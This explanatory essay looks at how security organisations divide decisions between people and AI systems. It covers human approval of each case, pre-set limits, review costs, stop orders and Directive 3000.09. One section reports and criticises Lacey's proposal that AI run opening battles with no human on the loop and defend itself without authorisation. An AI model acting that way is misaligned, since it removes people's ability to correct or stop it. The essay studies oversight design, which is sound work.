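# How to structure human-AI teams for rapid decisions in security organisations

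## Decisions against a deadline and the ways to divide them

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that share a task and depend on each other's work. Military commands, intelligence services, cyber defence centres and control rooms increasingly use such teams. Software sorts incoming information, proposes actions and sometimes carries them out, and people have less and less time to judge its output. Designers of these teams must allocate decision rights, meaning the authority to choose, approve, veto or stop an action. Proposals for this fall roughly into four groups. In the first, a person decides each case with advice from an AI system. In the second, people set limits in advance and AI acts within them. In the third, small staffs working with AI agents replace large staffs. The fourth separates the roles and deliberately keeps some steps slow. How well each approach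 works depends largely on how much time is available and how serious a mistake would be.

In air defence at sea, both waiting and acting can kill. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, after the Houthi movement in Yemen had launched drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's strike group. The cruiser's crew mistook two of the American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired an interceptor at each. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reconstructs the event from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it, and the other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to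 hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Nobody died or suffered a major injury, according to *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025).

The crew had equipment meant to prevent this. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) recognises friendly aircraft by their coded radio replies, and Link 16 is a data network that lets ships and jets share information about who is where. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had dropped out for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. The ship's displays labelled the two jets "unknown", and observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire imprudent given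 the information available at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

A captain who holds fire to make sure runs the opposite risk, that a real missile hits the ship. Eleven months earlier, a Houthi missile had come within a nautical mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's rapid-fire gun, its last layer of defence, destroyed it. Navy Times, in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), could not establish why the longer-range weapons had not stopped it sooner, so the case does not show that anyone hesitated. A retired captain suggested that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it early. The case does, however, give an idea of how small the margin can be. If the Gettysburg's two contacts had been what the crew believed, another minute of checking might have led to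 the loss of the ship.

In detection terms, firing on a friendly jet is a false positive (a harmless case judged a threat), and letting a real missile through is a false negative (a real threat judged harmless). A crew that becomes more cautious about one error usually becomes more exposed to the other, unless it gets better information. Friendly jets have also been shot down in incidents other than the Gettysburg's. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake during Iranian attacks in March 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, according to CBS News's *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

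### The steps of a decision

A decision like the Gettysburg captain's can be divided into gathering information, interpreting it, generating options, choosing one, acting on it and reviewing the result while there is still time to correct it. On the cruiser, radar, IFF and Link 16 gathered the information. The watch team and the ship's combat system, Aegis, turned the returns into labelled tracks. The captain chose, the missile system executed, and the review consisted of people on several ships and aircraft trying to get a message through. A person, a machine or both can do each step. Aegis is older automation and not AI in the current sense, but its work meets people's work at the same points as AI's does now.

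Most later work on dividing the steps starts from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Selection includes both generating options and choosing among them. The model does not treat review as a separate function, but it deserves a separate line here because stopping a wrong action took longer than any other step on the night in question.

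Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For selection and action, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without prior approval or a chance to veto. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it determines that a report is necessary at level 9. At level 10 it operates with no human involvement.

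The four functions can be automated to different levels. A ship can track contacts automatically, leave their identification partly to sailors and reserve the launch for the captain. To choose the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues would look first at how an arrangement affects the people in it, then at how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. The effect on people comes first because automation, besides removing some human work, changes the work that remains and can add new coordination work.

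*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports uneven results from an experiment in which volunteers handled a changing control task with different steps automated. While the automation worked, they performed best when it carried out the actions, but when it failed, people it had replaced at that step recovered worse. Having the machine choose between options reduced their workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but raised performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when people and machine generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. The experiment used one laboratory task and took place decades before systems that can write a plan in prose, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. The results are still a reason not to assume that sharing a step between people and machine is always the safe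 choice.

### What makes it a team

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee in the United States, considers the whole team rather than the single operator. Besides the level of automation, the committee examined when a machine receives control, how small a part of the task it controls, and how authority is distributed among the team's members. It also distinguished two ways of changing the division of labour during a task. In adaptable automation, a person raises or lowers the machine's level of automation. In adaptive automation, the level changes automatically, for instance when time runs short or the operator is overloaded. The choice between them determines who or what has the authority to reassign decisions.

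In the chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the committee concluded that a person and an AI system together will outperform either alone only if the person can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. This contradicts the common assumption that the combination will do better in any case. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a teammate because he believes it misleads users about what the software can deliver. He argues that terms such as "supertools" make it clearer that people remain in control. The committee granted that his point has merit but kept the metaphor, reasoning that team members depend on one another without necessarily having equal authority. Search-and-rescue dogs, for example, belong to a rescue team but do not command it. The choice of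 term matters little for the design of a security organisation, because people depend on the system under either name. On the Gettysburg, the watch team depended on equipment whose state it did not know.

There is less research on teams that resemble a command post than the volume of publications suggests. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) collected 53 experimental papers, containing 54 studies, that used the term "human-AI team", and sorted them by features such as who leads, who depends on whom and how members communicate. In the largest group (18 studies, 34%), one AI system advises one person, who makes the final decision. An AI system in this role is an AI adviser, which sorts, assesses or recommends but does not act by itself. In the next largest group (11 studies, 20%), at least three members work at the same time in different roles and share the leadership.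 Games were the most common subject. Seven papers dealt with aviation, the military or space, and five with cybersecurity or other security work.

Hughes and Habli found no study in which the team's leader stood outside the team, though their search covered only papers that use the term "human-AI team" and so missed older research on decision support and automation. Real security teams nearly always answer to such a leader. The Gettysburg's watch team worked for a captain, who worked within a strike group, whose own staff could have ordered a ceasefire. The Navy's findings concern these connections as much as any individual. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the readiness of others on board to challenge a mistaken decision. An experiment with one adviser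 and one decider can measure whether a person spots bad advice, but not whether the objection reaches whoever is about to fire.

### Approving, supervising and deferring

Nearly every policy document on the subject uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it, which corresponds to level 5 or below on the ten-point scale. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Level 6, which gives the person a limited time to veto an action, is the clearest example. Level 7 qualifies only where an action can still be stopped or undone after the system has reported it, which is often true of blocking a network account but seldom of launching a missile. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that if a distracted supervisor fails to respond, the action goes ahead instead of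 being held.

Neither phrase guarantees that the person has much control. The Gettysburg, for example, had a human in the loop. The National Academies committee drew on a NATO working group's stricter notion, meaningful human control, which has five conditions: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with it, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. An operator who has four seconds to veto an action meets the first two conditions at most.

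People can also defer to a machine when they have all the time they need. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against other available evidence. An analyst who sees no alert may conclude that there is no intrusion, even though the system only flags attacks it can recognise. Something similar happened in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times quoted the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The missing friendly reply would have been evidence of a threat only if IFF had been working.

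### How long there is

The time available differs by several orders of magnitude between security tasks. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a February 2024 *60 Minutes* broadcast, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot at an incoming ballistic missile. The captain of the destroyer Mason said the crew sees such a missile one to two minutes before it arrives. Cooper put its speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, so it travels some twelve miles in fifteen seconds. These missile defence figures are first-hand, but the other entries in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

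| Task | Time to decide | What limits it | If the team waits too long | If it acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds | The missile's flight | The missile hits the ship or base | Friendly or civilian aircraft go down |
| Triage of cyber alerts | Minutes | The intruder's progress and the queue of other alerts | The intruder spreads | A healthy service goes offline |
| Strike on a moving target | Minutes to hours | The target's movements | The target escapes | Bystanders or friendly troops die |
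| Staff planning | Days | The commander's timetable, sometimes the enemy's | The plan comes too late to use | A flawed plan shapes many later decisions |

Triage, in the second row, means sorting cases by urgency or likely importance before anyone examines them fully. In cyber defence it takes place in a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Two measures of how well the sorting works are recall, the share of real threats that it finds, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats. Staff planning, in the last row, produces courses of action, proposed sequences of steps to reach a commander's aim.

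The source of a time limit matters as much as its length. An external deadline comes from events or an adversary, such as an incoming missile, and reorganising headquarters cannot extend it. A self-set tempo is a pace the organisation chooses. The daily number of targets in an air campaign, such as the American one against Iran in 2026, is largely self-set. Many tasks involve both kinds of limit. A strike on a fleeing vehicle has an external deadline, but headquarters chooses how many such vehicles to pursue at once. When someone argues that there is no time for a human check, the answer depends on which kind of limit they mean, because an organisation can slow a self-set tempo to allow the check.

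For external deadlines, the National Academies committee proposed dividing the time a system needs to resolve an uncertainty by the time available for the decision. The ratio should be much less than 1. If asking the carrier about an unknown contact takes thirty seconds and the team has fifteen, the ratio is 2, and the answer comes too late for that decision however accurate it is. The same query made an hour earlier would have a ratio near zero. Much of what went wrong around the Gettysburg could have been corrected when there was that much time. The carrier's air wing had not circulated its air defence brief to every unit involved, and nobody had told the watch team about the faults in the IFF. A team can therefore gain time for a fifteen-second decision by settling every question that does not depend on the missile well in advance.

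### What a check costs

Where there is time for a person to review each case, the next constraint is staff. The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 cases a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. If each review takes 20 minutes, the organisation needs 20,000 minutes of review a day. One post staffed around the clock supplies 1,440 minutes, so it needs about 14 posts. If each review takes two hours, it needs about 83. Each post must be staffed for 168 hours a week, which takes slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. The organisation therefore needs roughly 59 reviewers for 20-minute reviews and 350 for two-hour reviews, before allowing for leave, illness and training.

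These are minimums. Fourteen posts would be busy 99% of the time, and since real cases arrive in bursts, a queue would build up that the reviewers could hardly ever clear. If 200 cases arrived in a single hour, reviewing them within that hour would take 67 posts at 20 minutes a case. The formula also shows how long reviews can last when the number of posts is fixed, which is probably the more common constraint. With five posts, the same organisation could spend no more than about seven minutes on the average review. If a faster AI system then doubled the number of cases, the limit would fall to three and a half minutes without anyone deciding to weaken the review.

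Whether a check is worth making at all is a separate calculation. A reviewer prevents some of the AI system's errors and also overturns some advice that was right. The check pays when the first effect, less the second, outweighs the cost of waiting for it. In symbols, with *p* for the share of cases in which the AI errs, *c* for the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *L* for the cost of an error, *w* for the share of correct advice that the reviewer wrongly overturns and *M* for the cost of doing so:

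net gain per case = *p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *w* × *M*

In another example with invented figures, the AI errs in 5% of cases, each error does 100 units of harm, and a human reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3 units of harm per case. The reviewer also overturns 2% of the AI's correct advice, doing 20 units of harm each time. This adds 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.38 units per case, so the net benefit is 2.62. Review is worthwhile as long as the delay does less harm than that. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, review prevents 1 unit of harm and the net benefit falls to 0.62. When the delay does 1 unit of harm, the better reviewer is therefore worth waiting for, but the weaker one makes the outcome worse on average. Below a catch rate of 7.6%, review does more harm than good even if the delay does none.

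If the stakes stay the same, checking an AI system becomes less valuable as the system becomes more accurate. At an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 60%, the net gain from checking drops to about 0.20, and almost any delay cancels it. But if the organisation responds to the better accuracy by giving the system graver decisions, where an error causes a loss of 1,000, the net gain is about 5.60, more than twice what it was with the less accurate system. The system's accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whether a person should check it unless the organisation also knows which decisions the system will make.

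The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. It treats all cases alike, although an AI system's errors may cluster in the unusual cases where people also go wrong. It measures bystanders' deaths and lost minutes on a single scale, which many people would refuse to do. It also omits responsibility. The National Academies committee wanted people in charge partly because they are legally and morally accountable for what the team does, and that reason holds even where a check saves little. The most consequential simplification is to treat a reviewer's catch rate as fixed. Only experiments can establish how often people catch an AI adviser's errors, and haste may well lower the rate. If an organisation cuts its reviews from twenty minutes to seven, and its reviewers then catch 20% of errors instead of 60%, each check loses three quarters of its value even though the written procedures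 haven't changed.

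## The view that a person should decide each case and AI should advise

This approach requires a person to decide on every consequential act, such as a strike, an arrest or the shutdown of a hospital's network. Supporters are not necessarily wary of AI. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, that intelligence analysts who decline to use AI may fall short of their own professional standards, because software can search far more material than people can. But supporters believe a person's approval has value beyond the errors it catches.

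### What the person contributes

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from a personal mistake. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome, but wants it to inform the decision, not make it. Decisions in close combat depend on judging intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from behaviour and surroundings.

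The story better supports Ramos's other point, that someone should take responsibility for the decision, as Ramos did at once over the radio. It doesn't show that a machine would have done worse, since an experienced leader with several agreeing sources got it wrong. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean, but the Gettysburg's mistake happened at sea, so a lack of clutter does not make identification easy.

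*AI for Military Decision-Making*, published in 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a more general reason to expect gaps in the data. Combat data are scarce, and AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A computer can calculate where a missile will land from its speed and course, but nobody has an accurate model of what an enemy commander will do next. CSET holds that some of this uncertainty will always remain. People can at least use information that nobody entered into the system, such as a remark from a neighbouring unit an hour earlier. The argument from context is therefore much stronger for decisions that depend on an enemy's intentions than for those that depend on physical trajectories.

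The law of war is another reason for a person to decide each case. It obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to hold back if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Somebody has to weigh the two and answer for the result. A US defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". When a person approves each act, the person responsible is someone who knew the facts of the case.

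Looser arrangements can make it less clear who is responsible. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and the drones start hunting for single tanks. If they then break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. However, approval is a fair basis for assigning responsibility only if the approver was in a position to refuse.

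Voters and legislators also need a person they can question. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that political and ethical choices can be built into a system's design, where commanders no longer see them. One example would be a setting for how many civilian deaths a strike may risk. A person who approves each strike can review that choice only if they can see the setting as well as the target.

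The last reason is that an adversary who learns how a machine ranks cases can use that knowledge to deceive it in every case it handles. If a targeting system gives great weight to convoys that travel at night, the enemy can move by day, or arrange for a harmless convoy to travel at night. Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to the defence secretary, feared that an adversary might use something like the second trick to make a hastily fielded system harm friendly troops or civilians, because such an incident could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights in the host country. A person may notice a trick that fools the machine, but has little chance of doing so without examining the evidence behind the machine's ranked list.

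### Judgement as a skill that needs practice

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are mainly concerned with how relying on AI affects commanders over a career. They borrow the term *coup d'œil* from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian military theorist, for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. They argue that officers acquire this ability through education, experience and repeated practice in making their own judgements, so an officer who keeps accepting an AI system's recommendations gets less practice and becomes less able to recognise when a recommendation is wrong. They add that when many commanders rely on similar AI systems, the differences in outlook that help an organisation notice surprise and deception shrink.

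If this is right, an organisation can't give AI the routine cases and save the hard ones for people, because people learn from the routine cases. The evidence for it is thin so far. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong, but that figure measures deference at one moment. To show decay, researchers would have to test the same officers before and after years of work with an AI adviser, and compare them with officers who had worked without one.

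The argument counts against careless approval as much as against full automation, since a person who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day is not exercising judgement. Consistent with this reading, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers explain their reasoning in narrative form, train staffs to contest recommendations, and preserve the ability to work without AI.

### One decision, step by step

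Before any single case comes up, a commander has to decide whether to use the AI adviser at all. CSET suggests examining three things:

- **Scope.** The system should have a well-defined task that its users understand, in conditions close to those of its training data.
- **Data.** The training data should be good enough to support the system's conclusions, despite gaps in sensor coverage and enemy deception.
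- **Human-machine interaction.** The commander should judge operator and system as a single unit, including the operator's biases and the tendency of language models to present false information confidently.

Once satisfied, the commander authorises the tool for a particular time, place and context, and the unit adjusts its settings as conditions or risk tolerance change. CSET also proposes that operators in lethal operations pass an examination for their role and that units regularly renew their certification. These steps only permit the unit to consult the tool, and each act still needs its own approval.

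A strike on a vehicle might then run as follows. The sequence combines published recommendations with some rules that follow from the view itself.

1. The adviser shows the evidence before its recommendation: the images and intercepts, the time of each, and any sensor that is not working. The decider notes a provisional opinion. Someone who has already read "probable launcher, 91%" is likely to look for confirmation.
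2. The adviser shows its recommendation, the alternatives and its confidence in each. Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting such information in layers, with a plain statement for everyone and details of the system's performance and limitations on request.
3. The decider checks how old the evidence is, whether a source that does not depend on AI supports it, who else is near the vehicle, and whether the case falls within what the commander authorised.
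4. The decider approves, refuses or asks for more. The adviser cannot overrule a refusal, and silence counts as one. Anyone on the team, including the lawyer and the weapon's operator, can put the strike on hold. A superior can cancel an approval, but has to examine the case personally before reversing a refusal.
5. The approval covers one target and expires after a set time. If the vehicle drives into a market, the case goes back to the decider.
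6. The system stores what it displayed and for how long, along with the decider's provisional opinion, final decision and reasons. A "responsible AI officer", a post that CSET models on existing safety programmes, documents the system's flaws and the users' mistakes. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, adds independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure.

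Recording the provisional opinion takes a little time, but it lets the organisation count how often the advice changed the decider's mind and later check whether the change was for the better. The organisation can also use it to estimate how often its reviewers catch errors.

The demand for a source independent of AI matches what officials told Hughes and colleagues. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the research, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and included interviews, focus groups and a simulated scenario for senior officials. Officials were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when a non-AI source they could interpret corroborated it. They were also more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes. These findings don't establish that officials who follow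 these preferences make better decisions.

Hughes and colleagues also proposed accrediting AI systems for intelligence work and offering decision-makers short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. They thought the briefings might become unnecessary as decision-makers grew more comfortable with AI. If Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are right about deference, decision-makers would need the briefings most at that point. In November 2024, seven months after the Turing report, British defence had its own written standard, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. NATO's principles use a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase, on its face, requires a person to approve each act.

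### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known rule of this kind is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, and officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. The defence official quoted by NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires something else. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive sorts weapons by what is left for the operator to do:

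| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Does a person approve each engagement? | Senior review of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets | Yes, though one selection can cover a whole group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an engagement | No | Required, except for certain defensive uses against objects such as missiles |
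| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | No | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need. The officials approve a type of weapon and how the military intends to use it, not individual strikes. Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator can select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" in one decision, but not every tank of a given model wherever it appears.

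The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that what counts as appropriate can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. It defines "human judgment" as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require manual control of it. A commander could therefore study an area, choose a period and a class of target, and release an approved weapon that finds its own targets, without approving any individual engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive makes clear neither what level of judgement is appropriate nor who determines it. The flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city, but it means the rule cannot settle whether a particular strike needed a person's approval.

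The directive does not cover most AI advisers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it excludes cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon system, so it does not apply to software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported, but does not specify what that involves. Both were still bills in the summer of 2026.

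A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, so a revision may have replaced parts of the 2023 text.

### When cases arrive faster than people can examine them

The main objection to this view is that deciders will not have time for the six steps above, which take minutes at least. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Someone approving 1,000 strikes in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Approval would then be a formality, and the software that drew up the list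 would in effect make the decisions. This could be worse than open automation, because a signature on each strike suggests to superiors and the public that someone examined the strike, which weakens the pressure to test the software as strictly as an autonomous weapon.

Supporters can reply that an organisation in this position has too few reviewers or too many cases, and that it controls both numbers. CSET warns against "hasty or under-resourced decision-making" that rests on a false idea of what AI can do. The organisation can set a minimum time for each review and let that limit the number of cases, instead of dividing the available time among all of them. Five posts staffed around the clock, at 20 minutes a case, can handle at most 360 cases a day. If the AI adviser proposes 1,000 a day, the other 640 wait or lapse, because nothing happens without approval.

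This is a good reply when the organisation sets its own tempo, but some of the 640 cases that people don't see may be real threats. Someone must also choose which 360 they do see, and if the AI adviser chooses, it regains part of the influence that human approval was meant to remove. Hiring more reviewers avoids the cap but takes time, since they need training and the authority to refuse.

The reply fails when the deadline is external, because extra reviewers can divide up the cases but cannot add time to any one of them. The directive's exemption for operator-supervised defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" reflects the same constraint. Under such deadlines, supporters of case-by-case approval must either accept decisions made on very little evidence or have people set limits in advance and let AI act within them.

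## The view that people should set limits in advance and let AI act within them

Supporters of pre-set limits want people to set the goals, limits and priorities for an AI system in advance, and then let it act without waiting for approval. They think waiting to choose until a strike request arrives is too late to count as control. By the time a commander sees the request, software may have pointed the sensors, ranked the targets, suggested where to put the launchers and cut the possible plans down to three, leaving the commander to pick one.

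In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 essay in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's intent into the software before the operation begins. They call the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that a person who makes only the final decision inherits all the earlier ones, and that having that person approve every intermediate step as well would give up the speed that made AI attractive.

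If a system screens 10,000 contacts and passes ten to an officer, the officer judges only those ten, and the system decides the other 9,990. A rule set in advance about which contacts the system must pass on, or may never strike, applies to all 10,000.

Annett and Giordano's scheme, SYNTHComm, treats a system's behaviour as a signal with slow and fast components. The slow components, such as the commander's intent and policy constraints, seldom change, while the fast ones are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each component according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the circumstances. The scheme is a theoretical sketch, and its reliance on weights is a weakness because some limits have to be absolute. If sparing a hospital is only a heavily weighted preference, a valuable enough target will outweigh it. Annett and Giordano mention "structured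 constraints", which could serve as absolute limits, but say little about how they would work.

Armies already command people in a similar way. Under the US doctrine of mission command, as War on the Rocks describes it, subordinates adapt to events within the commander's intent. The doctrine depends on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants commanders to treat AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) as subordinates in this tradition. Nichols concedes that agents, unlike people, do not become answerable for the posts they take up, so the commander has to own all the risk.

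### One order for a whole war

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). Lacey expects AI that matches people at every cognitive task to control the decisive opening battles of wars after 2030. It would receive only one order, the commander's intent, which would probably be tens of thousands of pages long. Agents travelling with drone swarms would make the later decisions, and only higher-level agents could overrule them. Lacey rejects even a human on the loop, because a side that slowed down to let a person intervene would lose to one that didn't. People would still decide whether to start a war.

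Lacey weakens that exception by also proposing that the systems defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks first, since the opening battles might otherwise be over before a president could decide. Software would then have to determine whether an attack had begun, and if it was wrong, its "defence" would start the war. Lacey keeps the decision to start a war in human hands because of past false alarms about nuclear attack, which are just as good a reason not to let software determine that the enemy has started one.

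Lacey admits that the systems may break down when they meet something outside their training data. No person would be able to step in during the opening battles. The claim that the slower side always loses also assumes that speed barely reduces accuracy, but a force can lose a battle by quickly hitting the wrong targets.

### Writing the limits

In more modest versions, a person can still intervene. The commander specifies where the system may act, for how long, against what type of target and at what level of confidence. A cap on the number of actions also limits the damage from a repeated error. The U.S. Department of Defense already requires part of this. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator.

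The right confidence level depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *q* be the probability that a case is a real threat, *F* the cost of acting on a harmless case, and *N* the cost of leaving a real threat alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *q* × *N*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *N*)

Engineers can estimate *q*, but the commander should judge how much worse one error is than the other. The confidence score a system displays may differ from *q*. If only 60% of the contacts it scores at 90% turn out to be threats, a 90% limit is much looser than it looks.

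The case also returns to a person if the target leaves the area, the authorisation expires, two sources disagree, or a sensor that the decision depends on stops working. A rule about failed sensors might have helped on the Gettysburg, if the ship's systems had detected the IFF fault and reported it to the watch. Each condition needs a default for when nobody answers. The natural default for a strike is to hold fire, but a ship under missile attack may sink if it does so.

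Anyone on watch should be able to tighten the limits at once, but only a commander outside the immediate fight should be able to loosen them, and any loosening should lapse after a set time. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Some changes need no new hardware. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone and which the company markets as having an "operator on the loop". Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final call on each target, a step that an order could remove.

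To stop an AI system, someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop, and get the order through, and then the system has to comply. Each step takes time, and all four must be finished before the action becomes irreversible. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes went by before the order came. Jamming can also block the order. According to Just Security, Russia has used a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without any radio link. A stop order can't reach a weapon operating without a link, so the weapon's authority to attack has to expire after a set time unless the operator renews it.

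The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum calls for "steerable" and "controllable" systems. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also calls for contracts that prevent vendors from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. That protects a unit from losing its software during an operation, but it also means that the military can't count on the manufacturer to shut a system down in an emergency.

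### An incoming missile and an infected laptop

Missile defence and the isolation of a compromised computer are both candidates for automatic action, because waiting for approval can be costly. The limits for each might look like this:

| | Incoming missile | Compromised computer |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when | One sector around the ship, for one watch | Staff laptops, at any hour |
| What the system may act on | Fast objects closing on the ship, outside the corridors for friendly aircraft | Machines that show signs of a known attack |
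| Cap | A set number of interceptors | 20 machines an hour |
| What returns the case to a person | An IFF fault, or sensors that disagree | A protected server, or the cap |
| Default if nobody answers | Fire or hold, as the commander chose beforehand | Leave the server connected and alert a senior analyst |
| What a stop order does | Prevents the next launch, but may come too late for the last one | Reconnects the machine |

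Suppose the laptop raises an alert at two in the morning. The system cuts it off from everything except the channel that analysts use to examine it. An analyst examines the laptop within twenty minutes and reconnects it if the alert was false. If a wrongful isolation does 1 unit of harm and a spreading intruder does 99, isolation is the better choice under the formula whenever the probability of an intrusion is above 1%. The threshold can be this low only because somebody reviews the case soon afterwards, which keeps *F* small. If nobody reviews it until Monday, *F* rises and the threshold should rise too.

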